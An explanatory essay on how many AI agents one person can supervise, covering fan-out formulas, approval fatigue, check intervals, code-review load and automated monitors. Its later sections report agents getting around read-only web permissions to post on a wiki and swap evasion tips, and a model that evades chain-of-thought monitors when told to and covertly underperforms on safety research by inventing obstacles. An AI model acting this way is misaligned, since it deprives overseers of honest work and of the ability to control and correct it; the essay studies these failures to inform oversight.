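If the agent moving the ticket shop to a new payment company can work alone for three hours, the developer can start a second agent on the seating plans and a third on the monthly accounts. Eventually, briefing the agents and reading what they produce takes up all of the developer's time. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers worked out where that limit lies for people operating several machines at once.

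### How many agents can one person run?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that has to cross a field of rocks and trees. The user gives it a compass direction and a distance. It drives until it has covered the distance or hits an obstacle, then waits. The time it can go without attention before its progress drops below an acceptable level is its neglect time, NT. The attention it then needs is the interaction time, IT. Each robot takes up a fraction IT/(IT + NT) of the user's time, so the number of robots one user can operate, called the *fan-out*, is

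fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The agent that needed a three-minute check every five minutes has a fan-out of 5/3 + 1, or about 2.7, so the developer could run two such agents with a little time to spare. The agent with good tests ran for three hours and took 40 minutes to brief and review, so its fan-out is 180/40 + 1, or 5.5. It works alone 36 times as long as the first agent, but the developer can run only about twice as many of them, because briefing and reviewing each one takes 13 times as long as a check on the first.

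A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more finished work. A developer who spends all day on jobs that need 40 minutes of attention each will finish one job every 40 minutes, whether they run five or six agents for three hours each or ten for six hours each. Olsen and Goodrich point out that you can increase a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down. Longer runs help only if the developer gets more work done per minute of attention.

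What happens to the work of supervising depends on whether review time grows with output. In the table, briefing an agent always takes ten minutes, and reviewing a three-hour run takes thirty minutes.

| Length of unattended run | Agents per person if review always takes 30 minutes | Agents per person if review takes a sixth of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 hours | 10 | 6.1 |
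| 12 hours | 19 | 6.5 |
| 24 hours | 37 | 6.8 |

If an agent that runs eight times as long also produces eight times as much to read, the developer can supervise little more than one extra agent. In this case, the fan-out can never exceed seven, however long the runs are. Halving the review time for each hour of output would raise that limit to 13.

Outside programming, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can keep busy, can be close to one. On the *GDPval* tasks, GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes on average, and each review took 109 minutes. Dividing the combined time by the review time gives a fan-out of 1.04, so an expert who started a second agent would only add to the work waiting for review.

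Each machine also needs more attention as the number of machines rises. Olsen and Goodrich divide this attention into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. Planning depends mainly on the difficulty of the task, but with more robots it takes longer to choose one and to remember what it was doing. They think the difficulty of remembering probably limits fan-out more than any other problem, however capable the robots are.

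Software can choose which robot to show the user, but it may choose badly. If it always shows the robot that has made the least progress, it will keep showing one with a broken wheel, even though the best response is to abandon it. An agent stuck on an impossible request could take up a developer's afternoon in the same way. Automatic selection may even slow the user down, because someone who doesn't know why the software picked a robot takes longer to understand what is wrong.

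Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time also mixes how long a robot can manage by itself with how long the person thinks it can. Suppose an agent can work safely for three hours and needs ten minutes of attention at a time. One person could in principle run 19 of these agents, but a developer who doesn't trust them and checks every half hour can run only four. If the developer trusts them too much, an agent that gets stuck after half an hour sits idle or does damage for the rest of the afternoon. In a study of people operating robots, Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models, both based on neglect time, overestimated how many robots people could run.

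### Watching instead of approving

The February 2026 study by Anthropic shows how supervision changes as people get used to a coding agent. The median run stayed close to 45 seconds over several months, but the longest runs grew. The length that only one run in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

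People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

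This is plausible, but the figures compare different people. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. They may also give it longer tasks, which allow more opportunities to interrupt. The higher interruption rate counts against the idea that experienced users have stopped paying attention, but it can't show whether they interrupt when they should.

Claude also interrupts its own work. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. By Claude's own classification, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and it also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to ask for missing passwords or access (12%). People most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was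 slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

Some of these stops would be easy to avoid. If the developer provides the payment company's password before lunch, the agent won't have to stop at minute six and wait for it. A choice between two designs is harder to settle in advance, because the agent may discover the second design only while working. The developer might need two minutes to answer the question, whereas a wrong guess could waste the rest of the run. But agents don't always ask at the right time, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

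### Could people leave agents alone for longer?

Anthropic concluded that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason was that the longest runs lengthened smoothly, without the jumps at new model releases that Anthropic would have expected if better models were the only cause. Another was its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

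The smooth growth is weak evidence, because people don't all switch to a new model on the day it appears. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at one software company adopted each new model over a period of months. So a sudden improvement in the models could still produce a gradual rise in run length. The trend among Anthropic's staff could mean that they had been too cautious in August, or that the agent had improved by December and they adjusted at the right speed.

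Although Anthropic was cautious about such comparisons, it also contrasted its longest runs, at about 42 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon. Much of this gap disappears when both are measured in hours of human work. If an agent works four to eight times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of agent work equals roughly three to six hours of human work, about the length of task the model completed half the time. The longest runs were therefore already near the limit of what a cautious person would attempt.

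Most of the 45-second runs are probably weak evidence about trust, because a small task such as renaming a button doesn't need a five-hour run. Establishing an overhang would require finding tasks that the agent would have done well alone but that people interrupted or kept for themselves. There are probably many of these, especially among new users, but the study didn't count them.

Time horizons have also grown since February. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which strengthens the case for longer runs, although it comes from different tasks. Longer time horizons don't reduce the time a person needs to review a day's worth of work.

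### Two hundred requests for permission

Suppose the payment job takes 200 steps and the developer has to approve each one. Glancing at each request for ten seconds takes 33 minutes in total. Reading each one carefully for two minutes takes six hours and 40 minutes, on a job that would take ten hours by hand. With an error rate of 1% per step, about two of the 200 requests contain a mistake that matters, so a developer who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time. After fifty harmless requests in a row, the developer will find it hard to read the next one as carefully as the first.

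Because of this *approval fatigue*, adding approvals can make each one less useful. The developer is still formally in control and may get the blame for the two bad steps, but is unlikely to catch them.

People are already less involved when agents do more complicated work. Across Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Mistakes are probably also harder to see in complex tasks.

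Approving only the actions that are hard to undo would take far less attention. Anthropic's model classified 0.8% of the sampled actions as irreversible. At that rate, the payment job would have one or two such actions, and the developer could read them carefully in four minutes. Everything else would go through automatically, so the tests would have to catch any bad edits.

Something still has to decide which actions need approval. A fixed rule that covers only payments would miss an edit to a file that triggers a payment later. Even a simple rule, such as letting agents read web pages but not write to them, can fail. A second model can judge each action in context, but it will sometimes be wrong, and a developer who sees only the actions it flags won't see the ones it should have flagged.

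### The cost of finding out late

In mid-June 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it found a way to post on an obscure German wiki using only their permission to read. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how researchers found 18,000 posts there by agents that identified themselves as coming from OpenAI. The agents had a task that involved looking things up on the web. They asked one another for answers, pooled their results and exchanged tips for getting around their restrictions. The activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, and the company has since acknowledged the incident.

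Checking the agents' answers might not have exposed this, because a copied answer can be correct. Once the agents had shared answers, a correct one no longer showed that the agent could do the task itself. Anyone using the results would have had to work out which agents had read the wiki and when. The posts were also on somebody else's website, so OpenAI could not undo them by restoring a checkpoint.

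The damage from a mistake usually grows until somebody notices it, which makes it possible to estimate how often to check. Let c be the hours a check takes, λ the number of serious mistakes the agent makes per hour, and d the hours of repair that each hour of delay adds. If the developer checks every T hours, checking takes c/T per hour of agent work. A mistake goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the delay adds λdT/2 hours of repair. The sum is smallest when

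T = √(2c / (λd))

Suppose a check takes six minutes, the agent makes a serious mistake every ten hours, and each hour of delay in catching it adds an hour of repair. The developer then spends the least time by checking about every 85 minutes, which comes to eight and a half minutes of checks and extra repair for each hour the agent works. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the best interval only doubles, and the time spent per hour of agent work only halves.

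The best interval between checks is much shorter when mistakes spread quickly. If the agent is sending refunds to customers, and each hour of delay in catching a mistake adds 16 hours of phone calls and corrections, the developer should check every 21 minutes. An agent may therefore need more supervision in customer service than in programming, even if it makes mistakes no more often there.

The formula assumes that every check finds the mistake. If a developer spends six minutes reading a progress report that wrongly shows no problems, the mistake goes unnoticed and the damage keeps growing until a later check finds it.

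### Twice the code for the same readers

In a study of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software, He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted per month. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer adopted AI, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends.

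The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then AI wrote about 90% of them. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. He and his colleagues attribute only part of the doubling to AI, and their main estimate is that it raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026.

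The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

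Combined with the growth in volume, these percentages no longer suggest that people were reviewing less. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved the extra changes without reading them closely, though an approval without comment may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

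After adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. In the last months of the study, the company began using AI to approve some changes without waiting for a person. According to He and colleagues, the company kept up by having some changes bypass human reviewers, who hadn't become faster.

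The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. These measures would catch a refund page that crashed the shop on its first day, but they could miss one that slowly made the code harder to maintain. The company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. The gain in code from before 2022 was small and not statistically significant.

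Public projects show a similar decline in human review, but only for some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. Fewer than 30% of pull requests from those the paper calls "fleet operators" got a human review. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so much of the difference from other contributors already existed.

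### Did human work shrink or move?

Automated review gives people more to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026) reports that 79% of developers in the study used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. Between 13% and 23% let it post review comments by itself, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid. Only 25% used AI to decide which parts of a change deserved the most attention, though this might save more time than generating more comments to read.

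The study did not find that AI review eliminated the difficulty of reviewing so much code. AI review may still be useful, since teams with the most code to review may be the most likely to adopt it. Interviews with developers supported this explanation.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research, but that people remain involved and the overall process hasn't sped up significantly. The 88% figure doesn't measure how much work those people did, because a change that needed one sentence of instruction counts the same as one that an engineer spent a day correcting.

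Whether human work shrank depends on both the time per change and the number of changes. If each change needs half as much human time but there are three times as many changes, the total rises by half. Anthropic's staff intervened about 39% less often per session in December 2025 than in August, but a 64% increase in the number of sessions would have kept total interventions the same. Anthropic later reported that users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The agent may be working during some of that time while the user does something else, but most users clearly don't leave it running in the background and forget about it.

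The evidence from software therefore suggests that human work per change has fallen, and that much of the remaining work has moved from writing code to specifying and reviewing it. It is unclear whether total human work has fallen, because companies have used the time saved to produce more. He et al. found that developers worked about one more day a month after the company's push, and that the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

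The move to reviewing also depends on people reading the code. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher named Yang, who thinks AI is still too poor at judging its own results and that Anthropic's developers must check its code line by line. Few companies could do that at three times the volume. In the company that He and colleagues studied, nobody opened a review on about a third of the changes.

Programmers can take this risk because they have automatic tests and can usually reverse a bad change. A hospital that followed a third of an agent's treatment plans without reading them would have neither protection. In such work, review time will probably fall more slowly, or skipping review will do more harm.

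### Leaving the watching to software

Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes "management by exception", in which software continuously assigns tasks from a list to agents and a person steps in only when something fails. This would greatly increase the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, because most runs would need no attention. It works only if the software detects failures.

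A common monitor is a second model that reads an agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text the agent writes while reasoning. An agent that writes "I'll delete the failing tests" is easy to catch. But even a good monitor creates work. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, and the agent does something seriously wrong in ten of them. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other runs produces about 109 alerts. At ten minutes each, these take about 18 hours to investigate, and only one in twelve is real. Staff who spend their days dismissing false alarms face the same temptation as the developer with 200 requests for permission.

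Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more real problems through. The company will also struggle to measure how many problems the monitor misses, since nobody investigates a run that didn't cause an alert.

The chain of thought may also become less informative. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitors when testers told them to try. It found no sign that they hid reasoning inside ordinary text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which a model can do without writing much down. Astra was also less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. These results give little reason to think that Astra often evades monitors without being told to.

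Still, OpenAI relies heavily on this kind of monitoring. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, one of its safety researchers, said he was "deeply worried" by the decline and that there was no good substitute. Astra wrote down less of its reasoning than earlier models did. It also mentioned much more often than Sol that it might be in a test, so its good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, tested a lab's internal monitoring and also found ways for an agent to avoid it.

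Monitors have particular trouble catching an agent that does nothing forbidden but does the job badly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's behavior.

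A researcher reading one of these results would have had almost no chance of noticing the drop in performance. The tasks were hard enough that Astra failed most items either way, so a poor result looked like a genuine failure. If each graded item were an independent test, it would take nearly 500 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10%. OpenAI could make the comparison because it had matched tasks. Someone who delegates a single job has only the finished work, and may conclude that the idea was bad when in fact the agent didn't pursue it properly.

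The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would trouble people too. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A refusal would also have been far easier to supervise, because the researcher would have known immediately that the work still had to be done.
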